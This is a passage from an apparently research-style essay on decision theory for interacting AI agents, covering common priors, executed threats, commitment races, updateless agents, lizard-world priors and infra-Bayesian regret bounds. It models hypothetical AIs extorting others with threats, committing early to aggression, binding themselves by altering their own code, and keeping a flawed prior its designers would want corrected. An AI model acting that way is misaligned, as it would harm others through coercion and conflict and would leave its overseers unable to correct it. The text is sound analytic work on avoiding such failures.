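Two agents can also disagree because they started with different priors, even if neither has made a detectable mistake. Game theorists usually exclude this possibility. In papers published in 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi represented everything a player privately knows as its type, and assumed that all players share one prior over the possible combinations of types. Each player updates that prior on its own type, which determines what it believes about the others, what it believes they believe about it, and so on. Under this common prior assumption, players' beliefs differ only because their information does.

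Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents have a common prior, and the probability each gives to some event is common knowledge between them, the two probabilities must be equal. So if honest Bayesians still disagree after fully taking each other's opinions into account, they must have started with different priors.

Aumann also defended the assumption, arguing that people with the same information have no rational basis for different beliefs. The economist Stephen Morris reviewed the arguments for it in 1995 and found that rationality alone doesn't require the assumption. The first section's agents A and B, for example, both followed Bayes' rule from different starting points. More evidence wouldn't always settle such a disagreement either. In Clifton's ultimatum game, two proposers who started at 50% and 90% would never agree.

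Robin Hanson offered a different argument for agreement in 2006. He proved that Bayesians who agree closely enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. Suppose that two AIs differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. One assigns a probability of 0.6 to a class of rival agents being trustworthy, and the other assigns 0.2. If the first AI believes that chance alone produced its 0.6, and that the random numbers were unrelated to the rivals' trustworthiness, it has no reason to prefer its own figure. To keep that figure, it would have to believe that its prior came from a more accurate process than the other AI's did.

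Hanson's argument applies directly to trained systems, which may know a lot about how they came to exist. Mingard and colleagues' networks, described in the third section, learned different functions from the same data only because their random starting points differed. However, the argument requires agents to do more than follow Bayes' rule. They must also have beliefs about how they got their priors, and those beliefs must be consistent with the priors themselves. The argument also doesn't determine which probability the agents should agree on. And if the AIs came from different companies that used different data, each might believe that its own training was better.

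Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, thinks that AIs from different developers won't share priors about each other's private information unless the developers coordinate. Each AI also can't be expected to know the other's prior.

### How different priors can lead to an executed threat

In Clifton's main example, a threatener demands resources from a target and says it will do serious damage if the target refuses. The threatener might be committed to carrying out the threat, or it might be bluffing. If bluffers and committed threateners make the same demands, the target can't use the demand to tell them apart.

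Suppose the target loses 4 by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out. If it thinks the threatener is committed with probability p, its expected loss from refusing is 10p, so it gives in if p is above 0.4. A committed threatener makes the threat only if it expects the target to give in, because carrying it out is bad for both agents.

Now suppose the threatener believes that p is 0.6 and assumes that the target does too. It expects the target to give in, so it makes the threat. But the target's prior is 0.2, so the target expects to lose only 2 by refusing. It refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat.

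| Probability the threatener assumes | Target's actual probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.4 | above 0.4 | The target gives in and loses 4 |
| above 0.4 | below 0.4 | The target refuses and loses 10 |
| below 0.4 | either | No committed threatener makes the threat |

With a common prior, the two probabilities are the same, so the second row can't occur. A common prior above 0.4 still lets the threatener extort resources, but nobody has to suffer the damage. The size of a disagreement matters less than whether the two probabilities fall on different sides of 0.4. The threat would be executed if the threatener's probability were 0.41 and the target's were 0.39, but not if they were 0.9 and 0.5.

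The threatener in this example is overconfident about the target's prior, but a more cautious one could also make a threat that fails. Suppose it gains 4 if the target gives in and loses 2 if it has to carry out the threat. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the target's prior is above 0.4, the threat has an expected value of 1, so it is worth making. If that 50% is accurate, half of such threats will fail.

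A common prior wouldn't prevent every threat from being carried out in a more realistic model either. Suppose everybody agrees that p is 0.6, but only the target knows whether it would lose 4 or 8 by giving in. A target that would lose 8 would refuse, because its expected loss from refusing is only 6. A threatener that couldn't tell which kind of target it faced might still risk making the threat. Agreeing on priors therefore removes one cause of conflict, but private information remains another.

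A threatener might try to build a reputation for carrying out its threats. In standard models, a patient player who meets a series of short-lived opponents can benefit from acting as a committed player would, as long as the opponents initially think it might be committed. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) lets the opponents also be uncertain about how the signals they see relate to the player's actions. The player can then lose all the benefits of reputation if opponents are mistakenly sceptical, even to a vanishingly small degree, that commitment explains those signals. A threatener who assumed that its record had convinced everyone could badly misjudge the next target.

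### Agreeing on an equilibrium and a prior

Clifton treats the deployment of AIs as a game between their developers, in which each developer chooses a learning algorithm that will act for it from then on. Ideally, the algorithms would be in equilibrium, so that no developer would gain by deploying a different one, and would produce outcomes that all the developers consider fair.

Such a game usually has many equilibria. Clifton's example is a repeated game in which two agents can each insist or yield. If both insist, each does worse than it would by yielding. The average payoffs for some other patterns are as follows.

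| Pattern of play | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 always insists and agent 2 yields | 5 | −1 |
| Agent 2 always insists and agent 1 yields | −1.5 | 2 |
| They take turns | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 insists twelve times for every seven times agent 1 does | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Taking turns and receiving equal payoffs both seem fair. In an endlessly repeated game, patient agents can sustain either pattern by punishing departures from it. Suppose one developer trains its agents to enforce turn-taking this way, and another trains its agents to enforce equal payoffs. Both sets of agents will perform well in their developers' own tests. When they meet, their strategies won't form an equilibrium together, even though each is part of one. Each agent will see the other as cheating, and they may end up punishing each other round after round by insisting on their own patterns.

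The most thorough solution Clifton considers is for the developers to choose the learning algorithms together, including how the agents form beliefs about each other. If that is too difficult, they could agree only on how their agents will bargain in the most dangerous situations, or on a method for reaching a common prior in those situations. The agents couldn't just report their priors and take the average, because each could gain by lying. In the threat example, a target with a prior of 0.5 would report a much lower one to bring the average below 0.4.

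Clifton suggests that both agents choose a probability using evidence they can both see and a standard, agreed beforehand, for how well a probability fits that evidence. Suppose the shared record contains ten comparable threats that targets refused, and the threateners carried out three. Under the usual logarithmic score, 0.3 fits this record best. Both agents would use 0.3, so a committed threatener would not make the threat.

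The method needs a record of relevant past cases, and there will be none for the first dealings between superintelligences. Later, successful threats would still add nothing to the record, because nobody would learn whether the threateners had been bluffing. The developers would also have to agree on which past cases were comparable, and each might favour the choice that helped its own agent. Clifton notes a more general version of the problem, in which the agents disagree about what game they are playing as well as the probabilities within it.

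Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, raised several objections in the discussion of Clifton's post. He thought the basic problem was that an agent may not know who its partner is. In his view, talk of priors and equilibria added little to this and might even encourage solutions that work only for ideal agents. He also argued that if developers could coordinate closely enough to fix their agents' priors, they could deploy a single agent for everyone.

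Clifton replied that a strategy's success depends on what the other agents do, so developers need some way to select among equilibria. The formal treatment also shows that even ideal Bayesians face this difficulty. Another participant pointed out that separate agents may be unavoidable, or preferable because they avoid concentrating power in one system. Developers might also be able to agree on a few important points but not on everything a joint agent would require.

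Shah is right that priors are only one part of what an agent may not know about its partner. Treating them separately is still useful, because they are something specific that developers could agree on before deployment. Such an agreement would be much easier than merging their systems, though the threat example suggests that an agreement covering only a few situations would have to be precise about them.

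Shah also doubted that both agents could have correct Bayesian beliefs about each other, because of the regress described in the fifth section. The standard way around this is a common prior over worlds that contain both agents. Another participant noted that a common set of possibilities is enough for such beliefs to be well defined, even if the agents weight them differently. The constructions in the previous section show how hard it can be to supply such a set when the agents are as powerful as their hypotheses.

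Shah observed that if the agents' behaviour is predictable, it may be enough for one of them to understand the other. In the threat example, a threatener that knew the target's prior was 0.2 would not make the threat, and a target that knew the threatener was committed would give in. Both outcomes avoid the damage, but the target prefers the first and the threatener the second. Each therefore wants the other to learn and adapt instead, which can start a commitment race.

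## Acting on a fixed prior: updatelessness and early commitments

An agent that won't adapt can sometimes force others to adapt to it, which gives agents a reason to settle how they will behave before they have learned much. An updateless agent takes this furthest, because it keeps to the policy that was best according to its prior. The best-known theory of such agents is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) recalls that UDT looked like a clear advance at first, because it seemed to solve several puzzles at once, including counterfactual mugging, and nobody knew how long its open problems would remain unsolved.

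### Counterfactual mugging

In Soto's version, a stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the stranger asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the stranger gives the agent $1,000, provided the stranger predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, and the stranger asks for the money.

Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, because the agent already knows that the coin landed heads and that it will get nothing for its $100. But before the toss, it would have signed a contract to pay if the coin landed heads. The contract has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, while an agent that is sure to refuse gets nothing either way. An updateless agent pays without a contract, because it still judges its policy by the prior, which gave heads and tails equal weight.

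The stranger doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If its predictions are right with probability q, an agent that pays expects 500q − 50 dollars and one that refuses expects 500(1 − q), so paying is the better policy whenever q is above 55%.

An updateless agent can still use information. Suppose a game rewards it for pressing the red button under a red light and the blue button under a blue light. The best policy according to its prior is to match the light, so it acts as an updating agent would. Usually, what an agent does after one observation doesn't affect what would have happened after a different one, and then the two kinds of agent behave alike. They behave differently when somebody predicts the agent, because the prediction makes its payoff in one case depend on what it would do in another.

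The case is more puzzling if a digit of pi replaces the coin. The stranger now asks for $100 if the trillionth digit is even, and pays $1,000 if it is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. An agent that hasn't computed the digit, and trusts that the stranger didn't pick it with the answer in mind, might give each possibility 50%. The policy of paying then has an expected value of $450, as it did with the coin. But the digit could never have been different, and an agent with enough computing power would have known it from the start.

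An agent that expects this offer has a reason not to let the digit influence its answer, although the digit might be useful elsewhere, as in Soto's example of a quiz host who asks for it. If the agent knew that the quiz was the only other use, it could compute the digit for the quiz and then forget it. But an agent usually can't foresee where a fact will help it and where acting on that fact will leave it worse off.

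### A prior that evidence cannot correct

Once the coin has landed heads, an updating agent gives tails a probability of zero, whatever its prior was. The updateless agent's decision depends entirely on its prior probability of tails, p. It pays when 1,000p is more than 100(1 − p), which means p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose the agent fixed its prior at 50%, but the coin lands tails only 5% of the time. A policy of paying then loses $45 per offer on average. An updating agent with the same mistaken prior loses nothing, because it refuses once it sees heads.

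The updateless agent would do better if its prior had allowed for weighted coins. Its best policy might then be to pay unless the stranger's earlier tosses had nearly all been heads. So the agent can respond sensibly to evidence that its prior allowed for, but it can't later correct a prior that was wrong about which responses would be worthwhile. The convergence theorems of the first section don't help, because they concern an agent's posterior, and this agent doesn't use its posterior to choose its policy.

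Like agent B from the first section after it signs its contract, an agent that becomes updateless early will keep acting on its early beliefs, including its guesses about mathematics and how other agents reason.

### Chicken and the race to commit

Strangers rarely make offers like this, but Soto argues that bargaining often has the same structure. He uses the game of Chicken, in which two agents want the same thing and either can threaten a conflict that would hurt both. Suppose each agent can either commit to aggression immediately or wait and respond to what the other does. An agent that waits yields to an aggressor, and for simplicity its payoff is 0 whatever the other agent does.

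| | The other agent yields | The other agent is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to aggression | 4 | −10 |
| Wait and respond | 0 | 0 |

An agent that thinks the other will yield with probability 0.8 expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 from committing, so it commits. Any probability above 5/7, or about 71%, would be enough. If both agents start with 0.8, both commit and each gets −10.

A prior of 0.8 is exactly right if one agent in five commits to aggression. Aggressors then earn 1.2 per meeting on average, even though 4% of all meetings end in conflict. Two agents can end up in conflict even when their priors agree. Here the damage comes from two priors on the same side of a threshold, whereas in the threat example of the previous section it came from priors on opposite sides. An agent at 0.8 and an agent at 0.6 would avoid the conflict, because the second would wait.

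Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that an agent that cares only about consequences will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. It therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other agent's commitment. Both agents might do better if they thought for longer first, but each gains by stopping sooner than the other.

An agent's commitment comes "first" if the other agent knows about it or has predicted it by the time the other decides, even if it is made later. Thinking about a rival can therefore be risky too. An agent that works through its rival's incentives may realise that the rival won't back down, and it will yield if it responds to that realisation. So it may prefer to commit while its ideas about the rival are still vague.

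Agents can also fall into conflict while trying to be reasonable. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each commit to punishing bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could have gained.

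For example, suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of energy and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, in proportion to the most each could get (100 and 50). If each has committed to the solution that gives it more, their demands add up to about 117. Each AI sees the other as a bully, and they may fight over the extra 17 units.

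One objection is that intelligent agents would see such a disaster coming. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have grown wiser. Another objection is that people rarely make ruinous threats. But an AI might be able to bind itself just by altering its code, which people can't do, and it may worry less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to deal with many equals. A third objection is that an AI foolish enough to rush into this would fall for other bad arguments for acting immediately, and so would never become dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't rely on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, though he once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad he had no way to make the resolution binding.

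### Whether an updateless agent has to avoid information

In a comment on Soto's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected to the idea that updateless agents are afraid to learn. In his view, an updateless agent learns by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. It never needs to stay ignorant unless another agent would accept a loss to punish it for knowing something. In the pi example, it could compute the digit, answer the quiz host correctly and still pay the stranger.

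Soto agreed, and admitted that he had caricatured the agent by calling it scared. But he pointed out that it still has to decide in advance which information may affect its actions. In Chicken, the best policy under a prior of 0.8 is to be aggressive whatever the agent learns about its rival. The agent can then study the rival, discover that it has made the same commitment, and go into the conflict anyway. Yudkowsky is right that the agent has no need to avoid the information, but it still gets −10. If it had let its action depend on what it learned, it would have got 0, but a rival that foresaw this could have exploited it.

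Each agent has to use its prior to decide which information to act on, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Soto argued that an agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which parts to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned, and a rival could exploit it in the same way. If the decision didn't depend on the new information, the agent would be following a policy it had fixed beforehand.

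Another participant in the discussion suggested a compromise in which an agent resists committed aggressors just often enough to make aggression unprofitable. If an aggressor meets resistance with probability r, its expected payoff is 4(1 − r) − 10r = 4 − 14r, which is negative when r is above 2/7, or about 29%. An aggressor that foresaw this would not commit. But against one that had already committed, the agent would lose an average of 3 by resisting 30% of the time. Soto added that a rival might also punish agents whose idea of fairness differed too much from its own. Whether resistance is worthwhile depends on how common such rivals are, which an agent that commits early can estimate only from its prior.

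Soto considered several claims about superintelligences, including that most would adopt the same degree of updatelessness, that this degree would be high, and that they could easily reach Pareto-optimal outcomes without commitment races. He said these didn't look "very likely", a term he used for probabilities above 80%, and that he personally thought them unlikely, meaning below 50%. He understood Yudkowsky to think good coordination was very likely, though Yudkowsky didn't give a number in the exchange.

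Soto's figures are judgements, not outputs of a model. He also thought it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe. He worried about exceptions, particularly an AI that notices it might be in a race while some of its opinions are still arbitrary. Developers could reduce this danger by teaching a new system, before it can make commitments, things that are fairly clearly safe to know. They could also agree that commitments become binding only after a delay, so that each agent could withdraw after seeing what the others had done. But agents might then race to commit not to withdraw.

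### Which kind of agent would survive

Updateless agents might also become rare because they destroy themselves. Soto compares them to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. If a gambler can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, staking everything on every toss gives the highest expected wealth but only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten tosses. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule, which here means staking 20% each time, earns less on average but is much more likely to survive. Similarly, in a game of Chicken where 80% of others yield, an agent that always commits to aggression has only about an 11% chance of avoiding conflict in ten meetings, so few such agents will last if a single conflict is fatal.

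But agents that always adapt may lose most of their resources to agents that don't. Soto couldn't tell which pressure would be stronger, and he thought the answer might differ between AI training, competition on Earth and dealings between distant civilisations.

In the Chicken example, neither kind of agent would drive out the other if selection depended on average payoffs. Aggressors do better than those who wait when they make up less than 2/7 of the population, and worse above that share. Their share would therefore settle at 2/7, with about 8% of meetings ending in conflict. Real selection might work quite differently, especially if there are only a few superintelligences and no second chances. But the example shows that selection need not produce a single decision theory, even over a long time.

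### Lizard worlds

An updateless agent can also go wrong without a rival. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a hypothetical planet of lizards who value updating for its own sake. The lizards reward any agent whose policy is to act as an updating agent would, including in situations the agent would face only on Earth.

Suppose the prior gives this world a weight of 1% and Earth 99%, and the lizards' reward is worth $100,000. The policy of paying the counterfactual mugger on Earth is worth 0.99 × $450, or about $446, while the policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000. An updateless agent will therefore refuse to pay even when it knows for certain that it is on Earth and that the lizards' planet doesn't exist.

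Demski's point is that when people say UDT pays the mugger, they usually assume that nothing else in the prior interferes. A real agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds that might interfere. Demski isn't arguing that refusing is wrong, since an updating agent also refuses.

Dai replied that ordinary Bayesian agents have a similar problem. An agent might believe that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Demski calls this the heaven-and-hell problem and thinks it is easier to handle. The god would belong to the agent's own world, so evidence about that world can raise or lower the hypothesis's weight. Developers could also train the agent to value outcomes sensibly, and a preference for simple hypotheses would count against elaborate gods. But the agent on Earth still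 takes the lizards' reward into account even though it has already ruled out their world. A simplicity prior may not help much either, because the lizards could reward behaviour in many worlds, so their hypothesis wouldn't have to specify Earth. If there is a limit to how much the agent can value anything, though, spreading rewards over many worlds would leave a smaller reward for what it does on Earth.

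A reader objected that for every world that rewards an act, another might punish it, and the two would cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. In the example above, the weights would have to match closely to cancel. If 1% of the prior went to lizards who reward updating and 0.5% to lizards who penalise it by the same amount, the agent would still refuse to pay.

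In Demski's other example, a mugger returns every week and always refers to the same coin toss. An updateless agent keeps paying $100 every week because the calculation never changes. Many people would eventually feel foolish, but several readers didn't share this intuition. They saw the weekly payments as one mugging with higher stakes, and Demski later accepted that the example mainly convinces people who already agree with him.

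Demski also describes a condition called Eventual Learning. At each time t, the agent chooses its policy using its original prior updated on only its first f(t) observations, where f(t) grows without limit. If f(t) lagged 50 weeks behind, the agent would pay the returning mugger for about 50 weeks and then stop. It would also stop deferring to the lizards once its evidence of being on Earth was old enough. Demski uses the condition to show how far standard UDT can be from learning, but he doesn't claim that rational agents must satisfy it.

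A defender of UDT could say that a UDT agent passes up the best act in its actual situation only when its prior gives it a good reason to. Demski answers that such a reason is good only if the prior is good. Designers who gave an AI their best guess at a prior would probably want the AI to correct that guess if it later turned out to be bad, but a strictly updateless AI wouldn't do so.

### Revising the prior without updating

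If the prior is the problem, an agent might be able to revise it without updating in the ordinary way. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) uses that name for approaches that allow some changes in probabilities but don't update fully on the evidence. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) introduced the idea in *Open-minded updatelessness* to deal with hypotheses missing from the prior.

In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves before her but foresees her policy. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she doesn't, −1 if she swerves after the predictor doesn't, and −10 if they crash. She decides never to swerve, because a sensible predictor will foresee this and swerve. Then the predictor drives straight at her, and she considers for the first time that some predictors might be "crazy", meaning that they never swerve whatever she does.

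A closed-minded updateless agent would ignore this thought and crash. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have started with if it had known that crazy predictors were possible, then follows the policy that this prior would have recommended. If Alice decides she should have given crazy predictors a probability of p, never swerving has an expected value of −10p and being willing to swerve has a value of −1, so she swerves if p is above 10%.

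Alice doesn't update p on what she has just seen. If she thinks p should have been 5%, she stays on course, even though she can be sure of a crash because a sensible predictor would have swerved. Her policy would have lost 0.5 on average, which was better than losing 1. Open-minded agents can therefore still make the sacrifices that updatelessness requires, and they still depend on getting the prior right. Macé and colleagues don't say how an agent should choose the new weights, and reverse Bayesianism, the rule described in the fourth section, doesn't specify this either.

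Open-minded agents can also be exploited. If Alice's revised p will be above 10%, a sensible predictor can drive straight at her to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas she would have got 0 from that predictor if she had stayed closed-minded. Macé and colleagues define a second version of open-mindedness, in which an agent doesn't revise its policy if doing so would make it exploitable, but such an agent crashes into predictors who really are crazy. They show that in general no agent can both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer the first version, in which the agent is sometimes exploited.

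Macé and colleagues mention three possible reasons for an open-minded agent to become closed-minded. Open-mindedness may take more computation, lead the agent to beliefs it doesn't currently endorse, or change how other agents respond to it. In a commitment race, a rival might find a fixed policy easier to predict and so yield to it more readily. An agent could then give up its open-mindedness for the same reason that made it valuable, before thinking of the possibilities it was missing. Soto therefore doubts that open-mindedness removes the trade-off. He sees it as a way to find partial commitments that look good given what people now know about game theory.

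### Learning about logic but not about physics

Vanessa Kosoy, the AI alignment researcher behind infra-Bayesianism, agrees with Demski that an agent can't both stick perfectly to its prior and learn. She suggests that it keep its prior about physics but learn about logic. Such an agent would pay in the coin version of counterfactual mugging, but in the version that uses a digit of pi, it would stop paying once it had computed the digit. Kosoy believes her formal criterion implies something like Eventual Learning, but hadn't proved this when she made the suggestion.

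One of Soto's readers favoured a similar rule because it never discourages an agent from thinking. Calculating what a rival will do would always be acceptable, so agents would have much less reason to race to commit before thinking. The reader was willing to lose some money to people who make offers about digits of pi, since such offers seem rare.

Soto raised two doubts about Kosoy's rule. The first was that philosophers dispute whether there is a sharp line between logical and empirical facts, and it isn't obvious how an agent should classify a digit of pi that it reads in a book. He thought superintelligences might still agree on a classification. His more serious concern was that other agents might not follow the rule. A rival's program is a mathematical object, so an agent that learns about logic may work out that the rival is committed to aggression, and will then yield. If nearly everyone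 used Kosoy's rule, such rivals would be rare. But an agent that refused to learn about logic could exploit all the others, and some agents may start with priors that make this look worthwhile.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

An agent could limit how much it will give up in one possible world for the sake of another, instead of deciding which facts to learn from. Demski, crediting Scott Garrabrant and a researcher known as Diffractor, suggests treating the possibilities in the prior like parties to a bargain.

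In his simplest example, the agent has $500 and the mugger will ask for $100 five times, always about the same coin. Each payment would have earned the agent $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. Ordinary UDT pays all five times and ends with nothing. An agent that instead maximises the product of its final wealth under the two coin outcomes pays twice and keeps $300. If it pays k times, this product is (500 − 100k)(500 + 10,000k), which is 6.15 million for two payments and 6.10 million for three.

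*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) develops this into a more general proposal. Suppose people value either puppies or rainbows. A superintelligent AI gives the two possibilities equal weight and will soon learn which is true. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The best policy depends on whether people also care about what the AI would have done if they had valued the other thing.

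| Policy | Expected value if only the actual world counts | Expected value if both worlds count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

If only the actual world counts, an updateless AI makes what people value, just as an updating AI would. If both worlds count, it always makes rainbows, even after it learns that people value puppies.

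Geometric UDT prevents this by ensuring that the AI's policy is worth at least as much under each hypothesis as the policy an updating agent would follow. It starts from the updating agent's policy and calculates that policy's value under each hypothesis. It then looks for changes that improve on this value under every hypothesis, and picks the policy with the largest product of gains. In the right-hand column there are no such changes, because making more rainbows always means making fewer puppies, so the AI makes what people turn out to value. If puppies were twice as easy to make in the rainbow world and rainbows twice as easy in the puppy world, making whichever was easier in each world would double the value under both hypotheses, so the AI would do that.

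The resulting policy still maximises expected value under some prior, but perhaps not the one the agent began with. In the puppy example, the policy is as good as any other if the prior gives puppies a weight of about 52.6% instead of 50%. Demski calls the adjusted prior "fair" and the original one "honest".

In the example where both worlds count, one reader thought the AI should make only rainbows, because the people's values then treat both worlds alike and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if people really wanted an even mixture of puppies and rainbows. But if the equal weights only express the developers' uncertainty about what people want, always making rainbows loses all the value in the case where they want puppies. He would accept a slightly lower expected value to rule that out.

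The method may also limit the influence of lizard worlds, since it guarantees that the policy does at least as well under the Earth hypothesis as the updating policy would. But it doesn't stop commitment races. It settles conflicts within one agent's prior, so two agents could both use it while each expects the other to yield.

A broad prior causes a different problem. If one hypothesis values exactly what another disvalues, any change that helps under the first does harm under the second. The product of gains then cannot exceed zero, so the method has no reason to choose another policy over the updating policy, even one that is clearly better under all the other hypotheses. Demski expects such pairs to be common in priors that come from machine learning. He suggests requiring improvements only for a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the true one, but someone would have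 to decide which hypotheses to leave out.

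## Decision rules for agents whose prior may omit the truth

The hypotheses discussed so far assign a probability to everything the agent might observe, so one part of the world that the agent can't model is enough to make them all false. Some researchers have looked for decision rules that don't need a hypothesis to be right about everything. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality require that no efficiently computable strategy can exploit the agent indefinitely, and they don't require any hypothesis to be true.

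### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Suppose an agent sees two bits per round, an odd-numbered one and then an even-numbered one. It may bet a dollar at even odds on each bit, or decline. The even-numbered bits are always 0, and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent could describe.

A Bayesian agent might consider two complete hypotheses. Under the first, even bits are always 0 and odd bits are 0 with a chance of 90%. Under the second, every bit is a fair coin toss. Suppose the even bit is 0 and the odd bit is 1 in each of ten rounds. Each round has a probability of 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.25 under the second, so the odds move towards the second by a factor of 2.5^10, or about 9,500. The agent now gives the next even bit only about a 50% chance of being 0, although all ten so far were 0. It has rejected the first hypothesis for being wrong about the odd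 bits, and so lost its correct prediction about the even ones. Joint AIXI, in the second section, had a similar problem when a trivial rule explained half of its history.

An infra-Bayesian agent can use the hypothesis "every even bit is 0" and add nothing about the odd bits. Many probability distributions fit this description, and together they form a credal set, a closed set that also contains every blend of its members. The agent values an action by its worst-case expected payoff:

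E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], over all μ in Ψ

Here Ψ is the credal set and f is the payoff. Betting on 0 for the even bit wins a dollar under every distribution in the set. Any bet on the odd bit loses a dollar in the worst case, so the agent declines it. It is sure of $1 per round, and no sequence of odd bits can count against its hypothesis.

Updating takes more care, because an agent that judges each option by its worst case can end up acting against its own plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn at random. Ticket R pays $1 if it is red or yellow, and ticket B pays $1 if it is black or yellow. The agent chooses B, which has an expected value of $2/3 whatever the mixture, because R is worth only $1/3 if there are no yellow balls. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to each possible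 distribution and takes the worst case again, R is worth at least $1/3 but B might be worth nothing, so the agent would now pay to swap B for R.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* how the infra-Bayesian rule avoids this. For each distribution, the agent records the value it had expected from events that the evidence has since ruled out. If there are y yellow balls, this adds y/90 to the value of both tickets. R's total is then (30 + y)/90, which could be as low as 30/90, while B's is always 60/90, so the agent keeps B. Like the updateless agent in the previous section, it sticks to the plan that looked best at the start.

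### What the regret guarantees promise

An agent must still learn which partial hypotheses are true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure its success over T rounds by its regret:

regret = T · V − expected total reward

V is the highest reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not how the world would behave within it. In the example with bits, V is $1. An agent that loses its bets on the even bits for three rounds and wins all later bets has a regret of $6, however long it plays. Learning succeeds if regret grows more slowly than T. For instance, a regret of √T dollars comes to 10 cents per round after 100 rounds and a tenth of a cent per round after a million.

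Such an agent does not have to stay cautious forever. Suppose the odd bits are always 1, the even bits are always 0, and the agent's class includes both "odd bits are 1" and "odd bits are 1 and even bits are 0". Both hypotheses are true, but the second has a V of $2, so an agent with low regret under every hypothesis in its class must earn nearly $2 per round in the long run. A more common standard than Appel and Kosoy's compares the agent with the best action in hindsight, but in some of these problems, regret by that standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

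The learner forecasts by running a prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth. It sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds keep conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor keeps making money, which can't continue because the total is fixed. With a thousand hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the total error is at most about 12, where each round adds at most 1. Another bettor makes money whenever the market expects too much reward. The learner then picks actions that either have low regret or help tell the hypotheses apart.

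Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, for two kinds of problem. One involves episodes of H steps in a world with S states and A actions, where each hypothesis gives a credal set for what happens next. Over T episodes, the regret is of order:

√(H² S³ A T)

With ten steps, ten states and five actions, the bound is about 707√T. Since the agent can lose at most 1 per episode in this setting, the bound is no help until about 500,000 episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

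The algorithm is also too slow for practical use. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the first polynomial-time learner with √T regret for a special case where linear equations limit the average outcome of each action. A simpler version of their learner repeats one action for a block of rounds to average out the noise. It keeps a region of outcomes that it treats as possible, enlarges the region when an average falls outside it, and chooses the action with the best worst case inside it. The region may never include outcomes that are possible but never occur, which does no harm. But Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of this problem are NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast algorithm for them.

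### Partial hypotheses about other agents

Kosoy and Pathak cite the grain of truth problem as one reason for this work, and they regard it as still open in general, despite the progress with reflective oracles. Partial hypotheses make it easier for a prior to include something true about another agent. To negotiate with a rival, an agent might need only the true hypothesis that the rival can pay up to $10, without a model of the rival's reasoning.

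The episodic problem is equivalent to a zero-sum game in which the opponent chooses from the credal set. The agent therefore learns to earn, on average, about as much as a perfect player could guarantee, even if the opponent adapts to all the agent's past actions.

In the prisoner's dilemma of the fifth section, that guarantee is only 1 per round, while mutual cooperation yields 3. An agent could do better if it had a true hypothesis in which the other player rewards cooperation. But in Appel and Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis must hold in the same form every round or every episode. An opponent that stops cooperating forever after one defection doesn't meet this requirement, so the theorem doesn't protect an agent that defects against such an opponent.

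Commitment races can also occur between infra-Bayesian agents. Suppose that, in the previous section's game of Chicken, an agent's credal set contains every probability of aggression up to 20%. In the worst case, committing is worth 1.2, the same as for the agent with a single prior of 20%, so it commits. If the set goes up to 30%, the worst case is −0.2, which is less than the 0 it gets by waiting, so it waits. Two agents whose sets stop at 20% will both commit and get −10 each. An agent whose set goes up to 100% will always wait, and a rival that knows this can take everything. The agent no longer needs exact weights, but its choice depends on where it sets the upper limit.

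### The price of caution

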